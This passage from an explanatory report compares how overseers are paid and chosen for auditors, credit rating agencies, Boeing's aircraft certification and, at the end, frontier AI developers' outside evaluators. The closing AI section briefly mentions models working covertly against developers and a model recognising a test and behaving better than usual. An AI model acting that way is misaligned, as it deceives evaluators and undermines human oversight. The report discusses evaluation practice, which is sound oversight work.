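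The board has kept its legal powers. On 30 September a federal court in Washington ruled in its favour in a case arising from its disciplinary proceedings against two anonymous auditors (Plotnick, 2026, *The Future Of PCAOB Enforcement After Post-Jarkesy Win*). In November the board approved a plan for 2026 to 2030 and a 2027 budget of $350 million, about 3% less than in 2026. The SEC must still approve the budget. The plan promises faster detection of bad audits, but according to Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, the board will concentrate enforcement on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. An auditor who skips work on a company that turns out to be sound causes no such damage, so this policy could make it less risky for auditors to cut corners in good times.

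Kramer argues that the secrecy rules would probably not stop a congressional committee from demanding the draft inspection reports and the records of any findings that the board removed. The new Democratic majority in Congress may look more closely, and could use these documents to find out whether the Big Four's 8% was the inspectors' own figure.

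## Repairing credit ratings: the Dodd-Frank rules

In July 2010, eight years after putting auditors under public inspection, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law that included new rules for credit rating agencies. Congress gave the SEC more power to inspect the agencies, made them easier to sue, and told federal regulators to stop relying on ratings in their rules. Issuers still paid for their ratings. Congress also asked the SEC to consider taking the choice of agency away from issuers, which would have been the biggest change.

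### Inspection, separation and disclosure

The Act created an Office of Credit Ratings inside the SEC. The office must examine every NRSRO (an agency whose ratings US regulation recognises) each year and publish a summary. The Act, as quoted by A-Team Insight, also requires agencies to keep internal controls over whether analysts follow the agency's own methods.

In 2013 examiners found that one large agency and five smaller ones had not followed their own methods, and that four smaller ones had failed to separate analysts from business staff (Carrier Management, 2013). Five years later examiners found better procedures, but agencies were still departing from their criteria (ThinkAdvisor, *SEC Credit Ratings Exam Report Details Compliance Snafus*, 2018). Another annual report found that one agency had delayed downgrading several structured deals so that the issuers could rearrange them first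 (GlobalCapital, *SEC Cites Compliance Concerns At Credit Raters*).

The summaries do not name the agencies at fault, so a bad inspection costs an agency little business.

The SEC's rule separating sales from analysis took effect in 2015. It bars an agency from issuing a rating if anyone involved in selling also helps to set the rating or the method behind it. S&P would have broken this rule in 2004, when its "Client Value Managers" took part in discussions of the rating criteria. In 2022 the SEC fined the small agency Egan-Jones $1.7 million in a settled case, partly because its founder, Sean Egan, had been involved in both marketing to a client and rating it.

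Another SEC rule bars an agency from issuing ratings requested by a client that supplied 10% or more of the agency's revenue in the previous year. Egan-Jones sought a temporary exemption after one client asked for an unexpected number of ratings late in 2025, and the SEC refused in March 2026. Egan-Jones (2026) replied that the rule affects small agencies most and so discourages competition. It does affect them most, since a client that pays $5 million provides 10% of revenue at a firm with $50 million in revenue and 0.1% at one with $5 billion. But the smaller firm also has much more to lose if that client leaves. The rule's weakness is that it applies to each client separately, so an agency with 15 equal clients passes even if all 15 want the same generous treatment.

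The U.S. Code's *Registration of nationally recognized statistical rating organizations* also requires agencies to publish how their ratings have performed over short, medium and long periods, which the SEC standardised at one, three and ten years. A ten-year table shows how many of the bonds rated, say, A ten years ago have since defaulted. If an agency downgrades a bond a week before it defaults, the default still counts against the original A, so the tables address Partnoy's complaint that late downgrades make an agency's record look better. They are still slow to expose a bad agency, especially when there has been no serious recession.

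### Taking ratings out of the rules

Section 939A told every federal agency to find where its regulations relied on credit ratings and substitute another standard of creditworthiness. This was Partnoy's remedy for the regulatory licence, the permission that investors buy along with a rating. Congress gave the agencies a year for the review. The SEC finished its review in July 2011 but was still removing ratings from its rules in June 2023.

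Banking regulators replaced the ratings of securitised loans with a formula based on the riskiness of the loans in the pool, the share already in serious arrears, and the levels of pool losses at which a tranche starts to lose money and has lost everything. A bank cannot improve the result by choosing a more lenient agency. But a formula can miss differences between pools, and when it treats two different pools alike, banks have a reason to buy the worse one.

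The section applied only to federal agencies. In the United States, the states regulate insurance, and they kept using ratings to decide how much capital an insurer must hold. Ratings therefore kept their regulatory role in insurance, the market where private ratings later grew fastest.

### Liability that lasted a day

Experts such as auditors can be liable to investors for misleading opinions that they let an issuer include in the offering documents for a public sale of securities. An SEC rule had exempted NRSROs from this liability since 1982, but Dodd-Frank abolished that rule with immediate effect.

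The large agencies then refused to let issuers include their ratings in offering documents. This hardly mattered for ordinary company bonds, because issuers could leave the rating out. But SEC rules required issuers of asset-backed securities, which repackage loans such as car finance, to disclose any rating that the sale depended on. Without the agencies' consent, these issuers could not include the rating and so could not legally make the sale, and Ford's finance arm had to postpone a deal.

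On 22 July 2010, the day after the President signed the Act, SEC staff wrote to Ford's finance arm that they would not recommend action against issuers who left credit ratings out of their prospectuses. The relief was supposed to last six months, but in November the staff extended it indefinitely. Investors still got the ratings in other ways, and the agencies avoided the liability that Congress had just imposed.

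The agencies argued that a rating is a forecast, and that they should not have to compensate investors whenever a forecast turns out badly. The potential damages were also large relative to their fees. Damages of one percent on the $881 million Goldman deal of 2006 would have been $8.8 million, as much as the maximum fees on 65 such deals. But an expert can defend itself by showing that it made a reasonable investigation, so the agencies were not being asked to guarantee every bond. They could have consented to being named as experts on deals where they had checked the loans, and charged more for the work. The SEC gave way before they had to find out whether anyone would pay.

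Congress also made it easier for investors to sue an agency for fraud. A lawsuit can now go forward if the investors allege facts that strongly suggest the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate what it rated. This change is still in force, and it may have affected how agencies rated companies after 2010.

### The board that would have assigned raters

In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken that would have created a board to choose which agency gave each structured security its first rating. A majority of the board's members would have represented investors. The board could have assigned ratings by lottery or rotation, and it would have evaluated the agencies' performance each year. Issuers could still have bought more ratings from agencies of their choice.

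House and Senate negotiators replaced the board with a study. Section 939F required the SEC to examine the idea and then set up an assignment system, but only as it judged "necessary or appropriate". The SEC asked for comments in May 2011 and reported to Congress in December 2012, according to its list of *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies*.

Opponents argued that an agency guaranteed a share of the work would have less reason to do it well, and that investors might take an assigned rating for a government endorsement. They also doubted that a board could judge quality fairly, since it would have needed years to see enough defaults to tell a good agency from a bad one. Supporters could reply that issuers did not choose agencies for accuracy either.

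The report recommended no particular system but proposed a public discussion, which the SEC held in May 2013. The SEC has never proposed an assignment rule. It has relied instead on a 2009 rule that requires arrangers of structured deals to share the data they give the hired agency with any other NRSRO that wants to issue its own rating. An unsolicited rating could expose a lenient one, but agencies have seldom used the data because nobody pays them for the work.

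### Ratings after the Act

Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on credit ratings*, compared company bond ratings before and after July 2010. Ratings became lower, but they did not show the improvement in predicting default that would be expected if the Act had made agencies more careful. Agencies gave more false warnings, meaning junk ratings to companies that did not default within a year. Bond prices also moved less when an agency announced a downgrade, which suggests that investors learnt less from downgrades.

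The researchers think the agencies were protecting themselves. An agency that fears lawsuits and bad publicity has more to lose from rating a failing company too high than from rating a sound one too low. The effect was stronger in industries where Fitch had a small market share, because Moody's and S&P faced less competition there and had more reputation to protect. The result is a little weaker because the comparison covers only about two years after the Act, during a recovery. When few companies default, more of the pessimistic ratings turn out to be false warnings.

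Rating agencies had become stricter with companies before 2010. Baghai, Servaes and Tamayo (2014), in *Have Rating Agencies Become More Conservative?*, found that between 1985 and 2009 the average rating fell by three notches for companies with the same characteristics, although defaults had declined. Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, question how inflated the crisis-era AAA ratings were. They calculated that privately issued AAA mortgage securities had lost 2.3% on average by the end of 2013, far less than the mass downgrades implied. However, AAA was supposed to mean almost no loss, and the average includes a few securities that did very badly.

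An average can also hide favours to the clients who gain most from them. Some company loans tie the interest rate to the borrower's credit rating, so a downgrade can cost the agency's own client money. Herpfer and Maturana studied $900 billion of these loans in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* Under one of them, a $2.25 billion credit line signed in 2005, Disney paid 0.13% above a benchmark rate if S&P rated it A+ or A, and 0.14% if the rating was A-. A downgrade from A+ to A would have cost Disney nothing, while one from A to A- would have cost up to $225,000 a year. Steps like these let the researchers compare downgrades that raised the interest rate with downgrades that didn't, for the same borrower and even within the same loan.

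When the cost of a downgrade to the borrower was one standard deviation higher, agencies were 0.67 percentage points less likely to downgrade in any given quarter. That reduction is about a quarter of the usual rate, and it lowers the chance of a downgrade over a year from roughly 10% to 7.5%. The agencies were most reluctant where the client was potentially more profitable and where their own rating decided the interest rate. The pattern persisted when falling commodity prices visibly hurt some borrowers, so companies hiding bad news from the agencies cannot explain it.

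A downgrade typically raised a borrower's interest bill by only $520,000 a year, which is small for companies that borrow on this scale, so the risk of weakening the borrower was probably not a good reason for agencies to hold back. Borrowers facing a costly downgrade were also closer to default than others with the same grade, which is consistent with agencies having delayed their downgrades. The banks that made the loans seem to have known this, because they charged such borrowers more interest, but investors who bought the loans later did not get the same compensation for the risk.

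### The settlements

In February 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to the Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia over its mortgage and CDO ratings. Moody's settled similar claims in January 2017 for about $864 million. Both agencies accepted statements of fact about their conduct and promised to keep commercial interests out of their ratings.

These were large penalties, but they came about a decade after the ratings. If S&P's managers in 2005 had foreseen a 10% chance of paying $1.375 billion, the expected cost would have been a one-time $137.5 million, at a time when the three agencies together were earning billions of dollars a year.

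In January 2015 S&P agreed to pay the SEC more than $58 million, largely over its ratings of commercial mortgage securities in 2011, the year after Dodd-Frank. The SEC found that S&P had used a looser method than the one it described to investors, and barred it from rating that kind of deal for a year. A ban on one product is probably a more credible threat than deregistration, because investors can temporarily do without S&P's view of one type of security.

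Herpfer and Maturana tested whether the bias in loan ratings weakened after the government settlements and found no sign that it had. They also report that the bias was largely stable from 2001 to 2016. That period includes less than two years after S&P settled and none after Moody's did, so this stability is better evidence that the crisis and the Act failed to remove the bias than that the settlements failed to.

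### Ratings that only a few people can see

Since 2010, companies have increasingly borrowed directly from investment funds and insurers instead of from banks or the bond market. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, estimated this *private credit* at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion at the end of 2024. Insurers need ratings for these loans because unrated ones go into the worst capital class. They often get a *private rating*, which the SEC defines as one that an agency gives "to an issuer or a limited number of third parties" without publishing it (Callahan 2025, *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows*).

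American life insurers held $46 billion of privately rated bonds in 2018 and $481 billion, about 12% of their bonds, in 2025. These figures come from *Rating Without Market Discipline*, a June 2026 study by Li, Oh and Ricciardi, as summarised in Swedroe's *Private Ratings, Hidden Risks*. Moody's, S&P and Fitch issue about 95% of all ratings from recognised agencies, but three smaller agencies, KBRA, DBRS and Egan-Jones, supply about 86% of life insurers' private ratings.

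Both sides have strong incentives. A privately rated security usually has only one rating, so the rule that makes insurers use the lower of two ratings doesn't apply. The state insurance regulators' association, the NAIC, also replaced its six capital classes with 20 in 2021, according to Swedroe in *Market Knows Best*. The finer scale was meant to match capital more closely to risk, but it also means that almost every extra rating notch saves an insurer money.

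Rating agencies and their critics have argued in public since May 2025, when KBRA accused Fitch of misleading the market by citing a flawed NAIC study. The Financial Times covered the dispute in articles that Scope Ratings (2026), another rating agency, sent to the European Union's markets regulator. The NAIC study compared private ratings with assessments by the NAIC's own staff and found the private ratings 2.74 notches higher on average, with a gap of 3 notches for small agencies and 1.9 for large ones. In 2023, 109 securities moved from a staff assessment to a private rating, and 80% got a better grade. KBRA called the study "statistically unsound", and the NAIC withdrew it for further editing.

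KBRA had a point, because insurers pay for a private rating when they think the NAIC's staff have been too harsh, so the securities that switch are the ones most likely to get a higher rating. A gap between the two assessments also does not show which one is right. Yields do not show this either, because investors demand extra interest on bonds that are hard to sell as well as on risky ones. Drexler and Polacek, whose research Swedroe describes, therefore use later defaults to separate the risk of loss from the difficulty of selling.

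Li and colleagues avoid most of this problem by looking at losses. They compared how often insurers had to write down bonds with the same grade within a year because of lasting credit losses. Privately rated bonds were about twice as likely to need a write-down. Among high-yield bonds from the same company, the privately rated ones were 4 to 7 percentage points more likely to be written down. The measure is imperfect because insurers make these write-downs themselves, although auditors review them. But an insurer trying to hide the risk of its private bonds would delay writing them down, which would make the true gap larger than the measured one. This is the strongest evidence so far that private ratings are too high, though it comes mostly from years without a deep recession.

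Estimates of how much capital is missing vary widely. Li and colleagues calculate that lowering the private ratings by two notches would have raised insurers' capital charges by an average of $4.5 billion a year from 2021 to 2025. Absolute Strategy Research, a consultancy, estimated that insurers would need another $30 billion to $35 billion. Its figure is better read as an upper estimate because it used the gaps in the withdrawn NAIC study and assumed that insurers would want to keep their safety margins above the legal minimum.

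The agencies' best defence is that they rate private and public debt the same way. KBRA says it applies the same standards and controls to both, and that only the distribution differs. Even if that is true, private ratings can be too high, because insurers can choose the highest rating from among honest agencies. Egan-Jones says its public ratings were within 0.19 notches of another major agency's for 1,170 issuers. But that comparison covers public ratings, which anyone can check, and critics doubt the private ones.

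Egan-Jones had about 20 analysts in 2024 and issued more than 3,600 ratings. If each analyst worked 250 days, that is about 1.4 analyst-days per rating. The agency says its analysts have more than 13 days on average for a new deal, excluding subscription ratings and the monitoring of old ones. If that meant 13 days of full-time work, 20 analysts could rate only about 385 new deals in a year, so either most of the 3,600 were not new deals or each analyst was working on many at once. The agency also says it is paid for its ratings mainly by investors, "thereby assuring independence", but this does not address Fazeli's point that insurers gain from high ratings too.

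Some in the industry distinguish among the small agencies. Colm Kelleher, chairman of the bank UBS, warned in November 2025 of a "looming systemic risk" from insurers shopping for ratings. Marc Rowan, who runs the investment firm Apollo, called him "just wrong" and praised KBRA and DBRS, but added that Apollo's insurer did not use Egan-Jones.

### What regulators did in 2026

In March 2026 the SEC questioned whether Egan-Jones, which had applied to rate asset-backed and government securities again, had the resources to "consistently produce credit ratings with integrity". The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative Proceedings* (2026) cited findings from its annual examinations among the reasons for doubt. The examinations can therefore hurt a rating agency even though the public summaries don't name it.

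The SEC refused Egan-Jones's application to register as a rater of government and asset-backed securities on 12 August because it contained inaccurate information, according to *SEC Rejects Egan-Jones' Bid To Rate Gov't Securities, ABS* (Corso, 2026). Egan-Jones had lost the same two registrations in 2013 for falsely claiming a long record of rating such securities (SEC, *Egan-Jones and Founder Sean Egan Agree to 18-Month Bars*, 2013). Egan-Jones (2026) pointed out that the decision left its other registrations and its NAIC recognition in place. American insurers can therefore still use its ratings of company debt, the part of its business that critics worry about most. Bermuda's regulator had gone further in January and dropped the agency from its list of recognised providers. In October Egan-Jones hired a former branch chief from the SEC's Office of Credit Ratings to oversee its ratings,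 according to *Egan-Jones Taps Ex-SEC Examiner To Oversee Ratings* (Jarvis, 2026). That may improve its compliance, but critics of regulatory capture worry about this kind of job move.

The European Union's rules on rating agencies do not cover private ratings. The EU's markets regulator asked for evidence on these ratings in spring 2026, and KBRA's chief rating officer said he would welcome full regulation. In Britain, the Bank of England's head of insurance supervision said in April that insurers may use private ratings to inform their own assessments but not to replace them. This approach avoids giving the rating the force of a licence, but it works only if supervisors can judge the insurers' assessments.

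The NAIC still accepts ratings from every agency registered with the SEC, and more than 152,000 securities received their capital class this way in 2024. According to Mayer Brown's *NAIC Credit Rating Provider (E) Working Group Moves Toward Adoption* (2026), the NAIC has drafted a system for checking the agencies and hopes to adopt it by the end of the year. The system would focus on the ratings that matter most to insurers' balance sheets.

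It has also begun to use more than the rating for collateralized loan obligations, or CLOs, which are pools of company loans divided into tranches. Suppose two tranches both start to lose money when the pool has lost 10%, but one is wiped out at 14% and the other at 30%. They are equally likely to suffer a loss, but if the pool loses 14%, the thin tranche loses everything and the thick one loses a fifth. From the end of 2026, life insurers must count an extra $11.77 of capital, before tax, for every $100 of certain CLO tranches that are 4% of the deal or thinner and rated BBB- or below, according to Dechert's *NAIC Fall Meeting* (2026). An insurer can avoid that charge by finding a more generous agency only if the new rating is above BBB-.

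## Repairing aircraft certification: the 2020 Act and after

Only the FAA can approve a new airliner for service in the United States, so Boeing could not shop for a lenient certifier. But under the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) scheme, Boeing picked and paid the employees who judged much of the 737 MAX's design on the agency's behalf.

In the MAX crashes of October 2018 and March 2019, faulty data from a single sensor led the aircraft's new flight-control program, MCAS, to push the nose down. Inquiries found that Boeing had strengthened MCAS late in development without making this clear to important FAA officials. Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020.

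### What each rule was meant to fix

Since January 2022, the FAA has had to approve or reject each person Boeing nominates to its ODA unit, the group that acts for the agency. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (2021) explains that a nominee may work for up to 30 days while the FAA decides, but that the agency must review all of that work if it rejects the nominee. The FAA considers technical skill, past violations and character. This review can keep out unfit engineers, but those it approves still depend on Boeing for pay and promotion.

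In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the unit members who replied said they had felt undue pressure. The Act therefore makes it illegal for a supervisor to interfere with unit members' work for the FAA, for example by threatening them or giving them conflicting duties. Boeing must tell the FAA about complaints and must not stop unit members from talking to the FAA's safety advisers. However, the Act describes interference as "blatant or egregious" behaviour, which may not cover subtler pressure such as a disappointing pay rise.

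The disclosure rules respond to what the FAA did not know about MCAS. Boeing had assumed that pilots would react to a malfunction within about four seconds. One of its test pilots had needed more than ten in a simulator, but Boeing did not tell the agency. Manufacturers must now give the FAA details of automated systems and their possible failures, including any software that an aircraft needs to meet the handling rules, and must report what they discover later. The fine for hiding such information is up to $1 million per violation.

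That is a small sum for Boeing, which had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million on each MAX if the airline's pilots needed simulator training. The largest fine for one violation equals the discount on one aircraft. The Act bans such discounts. Criminal law was a stronger threat, since in January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay over $2.5 billion to resolve a charge that it had conspired to defraud the United States by misleading the FAA.

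The FAA had also delegated much of the judgement about MCAS to Boeing. It must now check the assumptions about how people will behave before it delegates system safety assessments, which examine what happens to the whole aircraft when something fails. It must also review at several points in a project whether a system is new or unusual enough to need closer attention. A second look at MCAS would have mattered because the version the FAA first examined was less powerful than the one that went into service.

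Finally, the Act changed the FAA's incentives. It repealed parts of a 2018 law that had directed the agency to streamline certification and make full use of delegation, and it barred the FAA from paying staff bonuses for meeting certification deadlines. By contrast, drug reviewers at the FDA still work to target dates that the agency negotiates with the drug industry.

Congress kept delegation in place. Boeing's engineers know its aircraft best, and replacing them with government staff would have cost far more than the Act authorised for recruiting and keeping experts at the FAA, which was $27 million a year for three years. The FAA must audit each ODA unit at least once every seven years and inspect it regularly in between.

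### The cockpit deadline

In both crashes, a faulty sensor set off several alerts at once, including a false stall warning that the pilots could not silence. The Act gave Boeing two years to get its remaining new models approved. After that, the FAA could not certify an airliner without an alerting system that separates urgent warnings from minor ones and helps pilots decide what to do first.

The small MAX 7 and the large MAX 10 were not ready by the December 2022 deadline. Boeing argued that pilots who switched between MAX models would be safer if the cockpits were similar, and its chief executive had said it might cancel the MAX 10. Congress lifted the deadline that month.

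In return, it required two improvements to every MAX. One is an extra estimate of the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air, calculated from other instruments as a check on the physical sensors. The other is a way to switch off false stall and overspeed warnings. One year after the MAX 10's approval, the FAA will stop clearing new MAX aircraft that lack these features, and after three years none may fly without them (PolicyRisk, *FAA Still Making Boeing 737 MAX Jump Through Safety Hoops*). *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) gives those dates as October 2027 and October 2029.

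Congress therefore gave up a better cockpit in two future models and gained improvements to the MAX 8s and 9s already in service, which the original deadline would not have affected. No study shows which of the two would have prevented more accidents. Boeing's threat was plausible, and it made the deadline hard to enforce. The SEC had backed down over rating agencies' liability in 2010 for a similar reason, but got nothing in exchange.

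### What the expert panel found

The Act also gave the FAA 30 days to convene an expert panel to review companies that design and build airliners under delegated powers, which in practice meant Boeing. The panel first met on 1 March 2023, more than two years late.

The panel had 24 members, including staff from the FAA and NASA, representatives of unions and airlines, and two independent engineers. Four members came from other companies with delegated powers. A recommendation needed 18 votes, so those four could not block one by themselves. Congress also let the panel enter Boeing's premises, read unredacted records and interview staff, if a majority of members agreed. The members read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and held over 250 interviews.

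The panel's report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, came out in February 2024 with 27 findings and 53 recommendations. Boeing had reorganised its ODA unit so that managers had fewer chances to interfere, but the panel thought managers could still retaliate, particularly through pay and the rankings used to decide furloughs. Unit members also doubted that Boeing's reporting systems would protect people who raised concerns.

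Interviews can show that employees fear retaliation, but not how many certification decisions that fear has changed. Still, a law against harassment does little to stop a manager from quietly ranking an engineer lower for raising objections. A separate body could set the pay of the certification unit's members, as a central fund paid the auditors in Gujarat, but Boeing would still control their careers after they left the unit.

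The FAA accepted all 53 of the review panel's recommendations in September 2024, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). Of these, 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both. The panel disbanded when it delivered its report, as the Act required, so the FAA tracks whether Boeing and the agency itself have kept their promises.

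### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, a door-sized plug filling an unused emergency exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug during a repair and put it back without the four bolts that hold it in place.

Most of the Act is about how the FAA approves a design, and this design was sound. The Act does require manufacturers to set up safety management systems, and it allows a fine of up to $1 million for each aircraft a manufacturer presents for clearance that does not match the approved design. But neither rule requires an inspector to be present when a worker replaces a bolt.

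The accident is also a reason not to expect too much from government inspectors. Besides approving the design, the FAA requires every new aircraft to have an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to fly. Boeing used to issue these certificates on the agency's behalf. Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) reports that Boeing lost this power after the door-plug accident, but by the FAA's own account, the agency took it back for the MAX in 2019. In its updates on the MAX's return to service, the FAA promised "in-person, individual reviews" of new aircraft. The Alaska aircraft was only a few months old, so the FAA, not Boeing, had cleared it to fly.

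By then the cabin interior covered the place where the bolts should have been, and Boeing had no record that anyone had removed the plug. An inspector at the end of the production line can check only what he can see and what the factory has written down, whoever employs him.

The FAA's strongest response was to limit MAX production to 38 aircraft a month. It also sought $3.1 million in fines for alleged safety violations between September 2023 and February 2024, according to Fortune (2025). An airliner sells for tens of millions of dollars, so the limit gave Boeing a much greater incentive than the fines to improve its factories.

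### Powers withdrawn and returned

Boeing kept its ODA throughout. The table shows the powers that the FAA withdrew and returned, along with the limits on production.

| Date | What the FAA did |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Took over airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft |
| 2022 | Did the same for the 787, because of production faults |
| January 2024 | Limited MAX production to 38 a month |
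| June 2025 | Renewed Boeing's ODA for three years |
| 29 September 2025 | Let Boeing issue certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft, in alternate weeks |
| October 2025 | Raised the production limit to 42 a month |
| 20 July 2026 | Let Boeing issue certificates for all MAX and 787 aircraft |

The alternate weeks amounted to a test of whether Boeing's staff would be more lenient than the government's. The FAA (2026) said it had seen "comparable production quality findings" over eight months, whoever issued the certificates. This is better evidence than a promise from Boeing, but the announcement gave no figures. Boeing's staff also knew that the FAA was comparing results, and that the company would get its full powers back if they did well. Unannounced reinspections of a random sample of aircraft that Boeing clears would show whether its standards last.

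The FAA has a reasonable argument for returning the power. In September 2025 it said that inspectors freed from issuing certificates could instead watch critical stages of assembly, when a missing bolt is still visible. The benefit depends on the FAA moving them there, since it could also use the time saved to employ fewer inspectors.

### The MAX 7, the MAX 10 and the call for speed

The FAA approved the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026. The FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, pilots' responses and cockpit alerts, the areas where it had relied too heavily on Boeing before. It also required a redesign of the system that keeps ice off the engines, because the old one could overheat the engine inlet and weaken the structure around it. Boeing had asked for a temporary exemption from the safety standard, but withdrew the request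 in January 2024, a few weeks after the door-plug accident.

The MAX 10 followed on 20 October. Centre for Aviation's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026) describes it as the first commercial aircraft "certified to the full extent" of the 2020 Act. That is true only of the Act as Congress changed it in 2022, because the original would have required the newer kind of alerting system. The Act also requires a team of government specialists to advise on each new type of airliner, but not on the MAX 10, which is legally an amendment to an existing design.

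On 28 July, Boeing's *737-10 completes final certification flight* (2026) reported that the MAX 10's flight testing was over but that its system safety assessments were only 32% complete. The FAA approved the aircraft twelve weeks later. The figure may count only finished documents, and engineers had probably done much of the work on the others. But the reasoning about MCAS went wrong in these assessments, and the research on drug approvals gives some reason to worry about difficult reviews that finish in a hurry. The FAA could ease that worry by publishing how many of the assessments its own engineers examined, and how long they spent on them.

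Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced the approval at Boeing's factory. He praised the extensive safety reviews but complained about the delay, saying, "To think that it took us almost 10 years to get here" (KJZZ (2026), *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max*). Three weeks earlier he had called for faster certification, citing long approval times and foreign competition (Ryan (2026), *Duffy Calls for Faster Aircraft Certification*). In June the FAA had proposed rule changes to speed up the approval of new airliners and bring its rules closer to Europe's (Shepardson (2026), *FAA proposes to speed new commercial aircraft certifications*).

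Delay is costly for airlines, which have ordered 1,555 MAX 10s, more than 30% of Boeing's MAX backlog, and must fly older, less fuel-efficient aircraft while they wait. Airbus's rival A321neo has been in service since 2017. But the ten years Duffy mentioned run from the aircraft's unveiling, not the start of its review, and include the 20-month grounding of the whole MAX fleet and the time Boeing spent fixing its engine anti-ice system. Speeding up the process by removing duplicated paperwork would help, but speeding it up by approving the old anti-ice system would not have.

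The ban on bonuses for meeting deadlines protects FAA engineers from one kind of pressure, but it does not stop a cabinet secretary from asking them to work faster. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford has said it is important for the country that Boeing succeeds. Congress removed promoting aviation from the agency's mission in 1996 because it could conflict with safety.

Boeing expects to deliver the first MAX 10s in 2027. The MAX 8 had carried passengers for 17 months before its first crash, so even a safe first year for the MAX 10 would be little evidence that the FAA's review was thorough enough.

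## Who pays, chooses and informs the outside checkers of AI companies

In the United States, the FAA must certify a new airliner before Boeing can deliver it, but no agency has to approve an AI model before its developer releases it. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, have largely decided for themselves whether outsiders check their work. By December 2026, outsiders were testing models by invitation and working for weeks or months inside developers' offices, while a White House accord and several new laws dealt with formal audits. These arrangements differ in who chooses the checker, who pays, what the checker may see, who decides what the public learns, and what happens after a bad finding.

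### Tests by invitation

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo studies whether AI models work covertly against their developers. Another regular tester is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do.

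In a survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named METR, Apollo, Pattern Labs, and the American and British governments' AI safety institutes as its outside testers. It said it reported their findings, where possible and relevant, in its system cards, the documents it publishes about a model's abilities and risks. OpenAI therefore chose the testers and wrote the account of their work that most readers would see.

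METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but it accepts access to models and free tokens, the units by which developers bill for use of their models (KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). It uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Other testers may take money. OpenAI set out its policy on outside assessments in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). According to a summary by Stan Ventures, a marketing company, OpenAI offers assessors funding or subsidised computing, never makes payment depend on the result, and reviews drafts only to protect confidential or risky information.

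The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, so taxpayers fund it and no developer can threaten its income. But it cannot force developers to give it access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company as among the first to sign voluntary agreements with the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If the UK institute finds something alarming in a model, it can tell the developer and the public, but it cannot stop the release.

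Apollo argues that testing only the final version of a model misses too much. A model can do harm inside the company long before it is released. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model in use. And a model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. Apollo has an interest in this argument, because it wants to place its own staff inside AI companies. But its main example, the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, did arise during development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it.

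### METR's work at Anthropic

From mid-August to late October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic invited METR to do the study, gave it internal data and let it interview staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI's contribution explained much of the increase.

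Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose this, and it printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It could also state its broadest conclusions about risk. Readers can therefore learn what METR concluded and how much is missing, but they have to take most of the reasoning on trust.

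Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. Both reasons are plausible and would justify the same redactions, so an outsider cannot tell which mattered more.

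METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 with a private version. METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to KSL, METR also said the public report understated how much research was speeding up. No rule obliged Anthropic to respond to either finding. McCandlish promised the company would publish its own analysis and announce new safety measures.

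Under a separate arrangement that goes further, Anthropic has given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly comparable to that of its own risk assessment staff, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. Anthropic also encourages employees to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues. It has given up the right to block METR's publications and may ask for redactions only in narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR may describe what Anthropic removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified.

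Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers, and METR is so far the only one in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but may publish without the company's approval. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Anthropic compares the top tier to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks, but banks do not choose their inspectors.

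### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

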